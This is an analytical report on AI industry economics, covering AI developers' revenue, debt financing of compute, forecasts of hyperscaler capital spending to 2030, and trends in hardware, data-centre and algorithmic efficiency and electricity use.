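Revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later and more than $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's passed $25 billion in February.

OpenAI's revenue growth then stalled, at least briefly. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is still growing rapidly. Two flat months are too few to show a trend, and revenue is about twice its February level.

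OpenAI's costs are a bigger concern. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as much as a year of revenue at its autumn rate. In the third quarter, its revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its compute bill has grown about as fast as its revenue, so revenue still falls short of costs.

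Hyperscalers need enough revenue from AI to recover the cost of their data centres. 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs estimates the five largest US hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year over the next few years to break even. The bank expects them to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, which $300 billion a year would recover in four years. If Goldman calculated its figure this way, a second year of spending at the same level would require another $300 billion a year, and four such years would require $1.2 trillion a year.

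新浪财经's *凯投宏观：AI投资明年将放缓，2028年恐下滑10%* (2026) summarises a note with a more demanding estimate by Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics, a research firm. She calculates that hyperscalers' AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify capital spending of more than $1 trillion a year. Tenfold growth in four years is about 78% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown faster than that over the past year, but from much smaller revenues. Redwood thinks the increase is possible but doubts it will happen, because AI would have to displace existing companies and workers much faster than it has so far.

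### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic is a good test of whether lenders will finance compute before the revenue arrives. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, and lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

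About $34.5 billion of the debt finances more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for this purpose borrows the money as the chips arrive, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which benefits from sales of the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold, and must then cover the guaranteed lenders' remaining losses up to a reported $29 billion.

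| Part of the debt | Amount | Broadcom guarantee | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | Yes | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries |
| A2 | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B comes to about $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. Some of that gap exists because B's lenders are repaid last, so the guarantee itself saves less than that.

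The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and use them to supply Anthropic with computing power, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Even with Google's support, the debt for one site, Lake Mariner, has an interest rate of 7.75%. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's guarantee.

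Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers. The case supports this for 2026, but the arrangement may be hard to repeat at a much larger scale because 87% of the chip debt relies on Broadcom's credit. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want the same arrangement to support more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. If the cost per gigawatt and the guaranteed share of the debt stayed the same, Broadcom would have to guarantee up to $600 billion, before any repayments.

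Lenders have also become more cautious. Investors' bids for big technology companies' bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice the amount on offer by July, according to Masoni (2026), in *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

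Financial pressure is greatest on neoclouds, which rent out AI chips and have no other large business to support them. Their revenue is growing at a record pace, but they spend far more cash than they bring in (Gibson, 2026, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*). Some bonds issued by CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, recently yielded around 18%, against about 5% for comparable US Treasuries. CoreWeave raised $3 billion by selling shares instead, according to Prior. In 2026, Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, both neoclouds, so part of its growth depends on companies that now find it expensive to borrow.

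### When spending exceeds cash flow

Hyperscalers can borrow much more cheaply, but they are close to spending all of their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before they invest. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that capital spending will take nearly all of that cash in 2026, and that a London research firm projects a $600 billion gap as the companies' commitments grow. Spending is growing faster than cash flow, so spending will probably exceed cash flow in 2027.

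Borrowing can cover the gap between spending and cash flow for a while. In August 2026 JPMorgan estimated that hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of high-grade debt, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). Suppose their cash flow matches the $800 billion they will spend in 2026 and then grows 20% a year. If spending grows 50% a year, it exceeds cash flow by $240 billion in 2027, $650 billion in 2028 and $1.3 trillion in 2029, and the companies' additional borrowing reaches JPMorgan's $1.7 trillion estimate during 2029. If spending grows 25% a year, they need to borrow only about $600 billion in total by the end of 2030.

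The calculation leaves out dividends, interest and new share issues, and lenders would allow more debt if profits rose faster. It still suggests that healthy companies could finance 50% annual growth for two or three more years without a sharp rise in income from AI. Growth of 25% could continue much longer.

### The limit on taking a larger share

Anthropic has increased its share of the industry's chips partly through a deal with xAI. It agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second. Josh You of Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers can no longer raise their share, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry's compute quadruples too.

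You writes that spending would then have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, spending would have to grow about threefold a year for compute to grow fourfold (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). The table shows what different growth rates would cost by 2030, assuming world output is $120 trillion in 2027 and grows 5% a year, including inflation.

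| Yearly growth in compute additions | Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2030 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0% | $1.0 trillion | 0.7% |
| 2.2-fold | 70% | $4.9 trillion | 3.5% |
| 2.5-fold | 92% | $7.1 trillion | 5.1% |
| 4-fold | 208% | $29 trillion | 21% |

The world invests roughly a quarter of its output. Growth of fourfold a year until 2030 would take most of that investment, which is not feasible unless AI transforms the economy first. Even the industry's present growth of 2.5-fold a year would take about a fifth. Most recent forecasts of spending in 2027 are well above $1 trillion, and starting from $1.4 trillion instead would raise every share in the table by 40%.

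Past investment booms are a rough guide to how much investment an economy can redirect. Parekh puts peak investment at 2.2% of US GDP for the railways, 1.1% for the internet and telecoms, and 3.6% for AI. The AI figure may be too high for a fair comparison because much of the investment takes place abroad. Goldman Sachs estimates that $581 billion of its 2026 total will be invested in the United States. That is about 1.8% of GDP, below the railway peak, but a few more years of 70% growth would take it well above that peak.

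### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov reached a similar conclusion from the cost of a single training system in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. He compared the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips planned for Stargate Abilene in 2026. Abilene would have about 160 times the computing capacity, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year. A dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year, so Nesov calculates that the cost of the largest system rises 2.35-fold a year. Abilene costs $22 billion to $28 billion. At that rate, its successor would cost about $140 billion in 2028, and the next system about $770 billion in 2030.

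Nesov considers $140 billion just about plausible and $770 billion unlikely unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.4-fold a year. The largest training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at 1.4-fold a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

The forecast has been accurate so far, with Abilene now at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, within the 1.0 to 1.25 million implied by Nesov's chip count. The budgets also look less implausible than they did, because five hyperscalers together already spend about as much in a year as the $770 billion that the 2030 system would cost. Analysts expect hyperscalers to spend roughly $2 trillion in 2030, according to Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*. The system would take nearly 40% of that, though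 a developer could spread the cost over more than one year.

Readers of the post raised two useful objections. One was that Nvidia would probably lose much of its profit margin in a slowdown, which would make chips cheaper. Nesov replied that removing the margin would cut costs by at most about 60%, and only once, which would save less than three years. Another reader expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold a year, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Growth would still slow in both cases, but the effect on AI could take time to appear. One reader thought that progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

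### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most analysts expect another large increase in spending in 2027 and a sharp slowdown in 2028. JPMorgan expects AI-related capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and quarterly spending to be almost flat by early 2028. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow 12% in 2028. 环球网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026) reports both forecasts, and also that Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 GW of data centres. Capital Economics expects spending to fall in 2028, according to Ma's *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (2026).

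Bloomberg Intelligence expects growth to slow from about 40% in 2027 to high single digits in 2028, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence also cut its estimate of neocloud spending for 2027–2030 from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. Prior reports that the firm's analysts blame financing and permits, and see no weakening of demand.

Goldman Sachs, the main dissenter, forecast in December that spending on AI infrastructure would reach $861 billion in 2026, $1.34 trillion in 2027 and $2.01 trillion in 2028, according to 东方财富网's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元* (2026). Two other forecasters are optimistic about 2027. The Swiss bank UBS expects hyperscalers to spend $1.75 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *瑞银：AI基建撑起全球增长半边天 云厂商明年资本开支达1.75万亿美元* (2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce, a market research firm,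 expects nine cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion.

| Forecaster, date in 2026 | Spending covered | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | +25% | +6% |
| UBS, November | Hyperscalers | $1.75 trillion | None given |
| JPMorgan, November | All AI-related | $1.4 trillion, nearly double | Almost flat by early 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs, December | AI infrastructure worldwide | $1.34 trillion, +56% | $2.01 trillion, +50% |
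| Morgan Stanley, by November | Cloud companies | None given | +12% |
| Capital Economics, November | AI investment | Slower growth | About −10% |
| TrendForce, October | Nine cloud companies | Over $1.5 trillion, +60% | None given |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | AI cloud companies | About +40% | High single digits |

Goldman forecasts that companies will install 20 GW of AI data centres in 2026, 35 GW in 2027 and 57 GW in 2028. But it describes only about 35 GW of the 2028 total as relatively low-risk, the same amount as in 2027. The rest depends on projects that have yet to start construction. JPMorgan's longer forecast implies a plateau in spending. The bank expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on new data centres between 2027 and 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, which is the same as its figure for 2027.

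None of these forecasts by itself implies a plateau in compute. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, compute additions would grow 17% in 2028 even with a 10% fall in spending. They would grow 38% to 46% if spending rose 6% to 12%, and 95% if it rose 50%, as Goldman forecasts. Even that 1.95-fold growth is slower than the industry's recent 2.5-fold a year.

The 30% improvement may not hold while memory is scarce. In September UBS estimated that memory would account for about 90% of the rise in AI capital spending between 2025 and 2027, largely because of higher prices, according to 潘, in *瑞银上调AI资本支出预测*. It expected memory spending to rise from $71 billion in 2025 to $923 billion in 2027, and all other AI spending to fall from $631 billion in 2026 to $525 billion in 2027. If that other spending is a rough guide to how much hardware companies buy, and hardware improves 30%, companies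 would add only about 8% more compute in 2027 than in 2026. Goldman forecasts a 75% increase in gigawatts installed that year, which suggests much faster growth. The two banks may be counting different mixes of companies and costs, but compute could grow much more slowly in 2027 even if spending is high.

Analysts have also revised these forecasts sharply within a few months. In June 2026 Goldman expected the leading US cloud companies to increase spending by 35% in 2027 and 8% in 2028, according to 鲍, in *高盛上调全球AI服务器需求预测，提升ASIC占比，云大厂资本开支受昂贵存储和强劲需求推动*. By September Goldman expected an increase of more than 50% in 2027. UBS's July forecast implied about $840 billion of hyperscaler spending in 2027, less than half its November figure. A single-digit forecast for 2028 is therefore weak evidence that growth will be that slow, although the recent cuts to neocloud forecasts show that revisions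 can also go down.

### Can AI pay for itself by raising growth?

Spending 5% or more of world output on AI becomes easier to afford if AI makes output grow much faster. Epoch AI formalised this idea in its 2025 GATE model. Investment buys compute, and more compute and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This automation raises output, which leaves more money to invest. The model calculates how much investment would be best for consumers over time. This can be far more than companies now spend, because the potential gain is the value of most human work.

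If spending rises to $7.1 trillion a year in 2030 and stays there, annual AI revenue after running costs must eventually reach at least that amount to cover replacing the equipment as it wears out. Wages make up roughly half of world output, so AI would have to do work worth about a tenth of all wages if AI companies kept the full value, or about three-tenths if competition left them only a third of it.

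GATE does not settle whether this will happen, because it assumes how much compute is needed to automate a given share of tasks. Its basic calculation also finds the best investment for society as a whole, given knowledge of how AI will develop. Private investors lack this knowledge and cannot collect the gains that go to users and competitors. Output may also grow more slowly than AI improves if people still have to do some essential tasks, such as physical work or getting permission to build.

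The St. Louis Fed estimates that AI-related investment, including data centres, contributed about 1 percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. But this estimate measures spending and does not show whether AI will earn the money back. According to UBS, spending driven by memory prices adds little to US output and mostly transfers income to memory producers in Asia.

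Timing is the hardest part for investors. Anthropic's chip lease lasts five years, so its lenders need their money back within that time, even if most of the economic gains come later. By the cash-flow calculation above, hyperscalers could increase spending 50% a year until about 2029, mainly on the expectation of future profits. To continue beyond that, they would need AI to raise their income much faster, or investors to lend far more than JPMorgan expects.

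## How fast are AI hardware and algorithms becoming more efficient?

How much AI the industry gets for its money and electricity depends on how much compute a dollar buys, how much compute a watt supports, what share of a data centre's electricity reaches the computers, and how efficiently algorithms turn compute into results. These four factors improve at very different rates.

| Kind of efficiency | Recent gain per year | Uncertainty |
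|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar (chips only) | 1.49-fold | 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66 |
| Compute per watt | About 1.3-fold | Two datasets imply 1.25 and 1.33 |
| Data-centre overhead | Under 1% | Little recent change in the average |
| Algorithms for training | 2.1- to 2.8-fold | Perhaps 1.35-fold at small scale |
| Algorithms for running models | Roughly 3- to 7-fold | Inferred from prices, so it includes changes in profit margins |

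### Compute per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on the H100, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters with one big change of generation are weak evidence for a trend, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as powerful. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective after about nine years, or 49% more each year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute has grown fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, which implies that a dollar has bought about 43% more compute each year.

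Epoch AI uses 30% in its spending arithmetic, which is below the whole interval. One likely reason is that the 49% covers only the chips, while buyers also pay for servers, buildings and power equipment. If these other items take half the budget, and the compute they support per dollar grows only as fast as compute per watt, at 30% a year, then a dollar of total spending buys about 39% more compute each year. The data also end in 2025, so they miss most of the recent rise in memory prices.

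Custom chips could provide a further gain. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Much of the advantage therefore comes from avoiding that margin, which is a one-time gain. Nvidia's two main Blackwell chips still accounted for almost 80% of spending in the last quarter of 2025.

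If hardware performance improves 49% a year per dollar but only 30% per watt, a fixed chip budget buys hardware that draws about 15% more power each year. Electricity use could therefore keep rising after spending on chips levels off. With the 39% figure for total spending, the annual increase in power is about 7%.

### Compute per watt

OpenAI's disclosures imply that compute per watt rises by about a third a year. Epoch AI's data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 imply a gain of 25% a year, because each year the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold while their power needs doubled. Both rates are rough, since each is a ratio of two uncertain estimates, but they are close to the 26% a year implied by Epoch AI's 2024 assumption of a fourfold improvement by 2030.

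In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained how individual Nvidia chips had become roughly 1,000 times faster at running AI models over about ten years. He credited shorter number formats with a factor of 16, specialised instructions with 12.5, better transistors with 2.5 and skipping multiplications by zero with 2. Power draw per chip also roughly tripled, so the gain per watt was smaller.

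Better transistors therefore contributed only about 10% a year. TSMC advertises that, at the same speed, its 2-nanometre process uses 25% to 30% less power than the process it introduced about three years earlier, which suggests a similar efficiency gain of 10% to 13% a year.

Transistors' energy efficiency used to improve faster. The energy needed to switch a transistor rises with the square of its voltage, and until the mid-2000s each smaller generation also ran at a lower voltage. But at room temperature it takes at least 60 millivolts to change the current through an ordinary transistor tenfold. If the voltage is too low, a transistor never switches fully off and wastes power through leakage. So chipmakers have been able to lower voltages only slightly since the mid-2000s.

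Efficiency gains from shorter number formats will run out. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs roughly a quarter of the energy of one that multiplies 16-bit numbers, and shorter numbers also take less energy to store and move. AI chips have gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8, and now 4. Only two more halvings are possible, and models tend to lose accuracy as their numbers become less precise. The measured trends leave out some of these savings. H100-equivalents count 8-bit operations, so they do not reflect a switch to 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's measure of performance per dollar multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

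Specialised circuits have also already provided much of the efficiency gain they can. Older graphics chips spent a large share of their energy fetching and decoding instructions. Newer ones multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction, which spreads that energy over many operations. Once this overhead is small, reducing it further saves little energy.

Designers can still specialise chips for different kinds of work. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues for this because AI agents vary widely in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory capacity and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory). When memory is the bottleneck, faster memory lets the same arithmetic circuits do more work without changing their rated speed. Further gains of this kind are possible, but they depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce.

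Today's AI chips are still far from the most basic physical limit on energy efficiency. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An H100 running at full speed uses about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 8-bit operation, more than 100 million times as much, although each operation erases many bits.

Current chip technology has a much closer limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the minimum energy such chips use to switch transistors, charge wires and cover leakage, and concluded that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023. If efficiency improved by 30% a year, that would take about 20 years, so physics alone should not stop progress before 2030. But if the other sources of improvement ran out, compute per watt would improve only about as fast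 as transistors do.

### Data-centre overhead

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 50% to the electricity used by that equipment. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, the average fell from about 2.5 in 2007 to about 1.65 in 2013. It has changed little since 2020 and was 1.54 in 2025. The average gives small, old facilities the same weight as large ones. Google reports about 1.09 for its own data centres.

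Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, cannot fall below 1. Lowering PUE could therefore cut electricity use by at most 35% at a data centre with a PUE of 1.54, and by at most 8% at one with Google's 1.09. An old facility that went from 1.54 to Google's level would save 29%, but it could do so only once. As AI computing moves into new buildings, most of it will already be near the limit.

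Further savings may not show up in PUE. The IEA finds that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and expects another fourfold increase by 2027. Operators are turning to liquid cooling because air cannot carry away that much heat. Liquid cooling replaces many of the fans inside servers, which saves electricity. But PUE counts those fans as computing equipment, so removing them can make a data centre's PUE look worse.

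### Algorithms for training

Researchers measure progress in training algorithms in two main ways. One is to compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

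The other way is to fit a scaling law to many models at once. A language model's prediction error, called its loss (L), falls as its number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) rise:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model became, and A, B, a and b are constants. To account for progress over time, researchers assume that better methods make each parameter and token more effective every year. They replace N with N × e^(gt) and D with D × e^(ht), where t is the time in years and g and h are rates of improvement. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year.

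*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.83-fold efficiency gain per year, which is the source of the "threefold a year" figure in many forecasts.

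This method attributes to algorithms any improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is an index of capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Using this model means assuming that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale.

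That assumption looks wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and compared the compute they needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the models with all the innovations were only 7.9 times as efficient.

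The largest efficiency gain came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and that gain grew with scale. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs, the design they replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better way to divide compute between parameters and data, adds another 3.7-fold at that scale because the earlier method worked less well for large models. Improvements that help equally at every scale add only 2.6-fold.

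Together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Gains that depend on scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues estimated 22,000-fold over the same period. Better data, improved ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations may explain some of the difference, or the extrapolation may be inaccurate. The gap between the yearly rates of 2.83 and 2.1 overstates the disagreement, because a 22,000-fold gain spread evenly over 11 years is only about 2.5-fold a year.

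Progress was much slower for small models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, or about 1.35-fold a year, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline, because transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do. If developers invented nothing new but kept training the same kind of transformer with 4.1 times as much compute each year, the historical trend for notable models, its advantage over LSTMs would still grow by about 63% a year. Researchers using an LSTM as the baseline would measure rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithms had not changed.

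Some measured algorithmic progress would therefore slow if compute growth slowed. A 63% gain from 4.1 times the compute implies that the transformer's advantage rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If compute budgets grew only 1.5-fold a year, the advantage would grow about 15% a year. Developers might also find fewer new methods, because some would show their value only in training runs too large for anyone to carry out. Better algorithms are therefore an unreliable substitute for compute in a slowdown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that when AI automates its own research, even a sudden jump in algorithm quality might raise capabilities only slowly if the new methods need more compute than developers have.

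The evidence strongly supports the direction of these results but only weakly supports their exact size. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than any leading model, and a small error in the estimate of how LSTMs improve with scale would greatly change the 352-fold figure. The older designs might also have performed better with better tuning. The study stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that reasoning improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, but reasoning models also cost much more to run.

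### Why estimates for running models differ so much

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compares published estimates of how fast the cost of running AI falls, which range from 3.23-fold to 1,000-fold a year. The paper's own estimate is 5- to 10-fold a year for a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Dividing that by the 1.49-fold gain in chips per dollar leaves a roughly 3- to 7-fold fall from better algorithms, smaller models and changes in profit margins.

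Estimates of how fast AI is becoming cheaper vary widely with the choice of test and starting date. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell 13-fold a year on average, including 16- to 19-fold in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in game-based puzzles.

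The price of achieving a given test score with AI falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. In one of their examples, an OpenAI model from January 2025 scored 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question, and another matched it less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents. A study that follows only recent records will therefore find a much faster fall than one that follows abilities AI has had for years.

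AI companies also sell some services at a loss, as one reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out, but this can explain only a small part of the fall in prices. OpenAI's costs were about twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Even if its whole loss went to subsidizing users, that would halve prices only once, whereas a 13-fold annual fall cuts them about 2,200-fold in three years.

Prices have fallen much more slowly across all models on sale. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Over 2025 and 2026, the price of the same model fell only about 10% a year, while the price of models of equal quality fell 52% a year, or about 2.1-fold. Roodman's figure is much higher mainly because it follows the cheapest model that reaches each score, while Zhu's index also covers expensive models.

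Zhu's rate depends heavily on how one measures quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data barely changes the ranking of models, but it changes the measured rate of price decline by two-thirds. The price of completing a task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

The IEA finds that the electricity used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. Chip performance per watt improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the reduction must come from smaller models, better software and fuller use of each chip.

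The improvement is much smaller for hardware alone. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, most of the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents came from having 2.6 times as much compute. Each unit of compute could do only about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Li's index captures this gain because it also counts memory and communication between chips, both of which are better in newer chips; Li explains the method in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). The index compares hardware, so it leaves out the gains from smaller or better models that make prices fall so fast.

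Nvidia's own comparisons show much larger hardware gains. Nvidia reports that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its H200 system on a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that the newer Vera Rubin system handles up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300.

These results are best cases on demanding work. The first benchmark requires every agent to run at a minimum speed, so a system that is too slow for a large model can serve few agents, however much power it draws. Its power figures cover only the chips and their memory, not the rest of the data centre, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Nvidia measured the 30-fold gain itself. Data centres as a whole will improve more slowly because they include older chips and do many kinds of work.

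### Electricity for a fixed task after three years

Suppose training a model to a certain score takes 100 GWh today, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.3. The electricity needed is the number of operations times the energy per operation times the PUE, so gains in all three multiply together. Compute per dollar affects only the cost of training.

| Gains included | Electricity after three years (GWh) |
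|---|---|
| Chips, with compute per watt up 30% a year | 46 |
| Chips and overhead, with PUE falling to 1.2 | 42 |
| Chips, overhead and algorithms at 1.35-fold a year | 17 |
| Chips, overhead and algorithms at 2.1-fold a year | 4.5 |
| Chips, overhead and algorithms at threefold a year | 1.6 |

Better chips and cooling together cut electricity use by more than half. Better algorithms could cut it to between 1.6 and 17 GWh, so they are by far the largest uncertainty. The lower rate of algorithmic progress fits small models better. The higher rates come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, and may not last if that growth slows.

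Energy savings could be even larger when a trained model performs a fixed task. At the IEA's rate of tenfold a year, which already includes better chips, a query would need a thousandth of the electricity after three years. That is probably too optimistic for tasks that AI has done well for years. Roodman and Bye find that the price of older abilities falls 4.7-fold a year. If energy use falls at the same rate, the saving over three years is about 100-fold. But users may move to tasks that need more energy. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning at length and running agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text, enough to cancel either saving.

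## Do efficiency gains flatten total compute and energy use?

The electricity needed for one task can fall a hundredfold while total use keeps rising, because people may run more tasks or choose harder ones. The best evidence that efficiency can limit total use comes from the 2010s, when the amount of work done by the world's data centres grew several times over while their electricity use barely changed.

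### The plateau of the 2010s

Nobody collects complete statistics on data-centre electricity, so researchers model it. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) combined data on the world's servers, storage drives and cooling systems with estimates of how much electricity each kind of equipment uses. According to co-author Jonathan Koomey's summary, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, while the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) rose 6.5-fold and storage capacity rose 26-fold.

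Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, give three reasons why data centre energy use grew more slowly than computing. First, virtualisation software let several applications share a server, so operators needed only 30% more servers to run 6.5 times as many instances. Second, servers and storage drives became more efficient, and servers needed about a quarter as much energy for the same work. Third, most computing moved from small server rooms to large cloud data centres with better cooling, and average PUE (a facility's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment) fell by 25%.

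If total electricity use rose 6% while PUE fell 25%, the electricity that reached the computing equipment rose about 41% (1.06 ÷ 0.75). More efficient cooling and other building systems offset nearly all of that increase.

The plateau is uncertain, despite the precise numbers reported for it. David Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* gives estimates for 2020 of 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Ralph Hintemann's group. Mytton and colleagues reviewed 258 published estimates and found only these two groups' global models credible. But even if electricity use had doubled to 400 TWh, each instance would have used less than a third as much electricity as in 2010.

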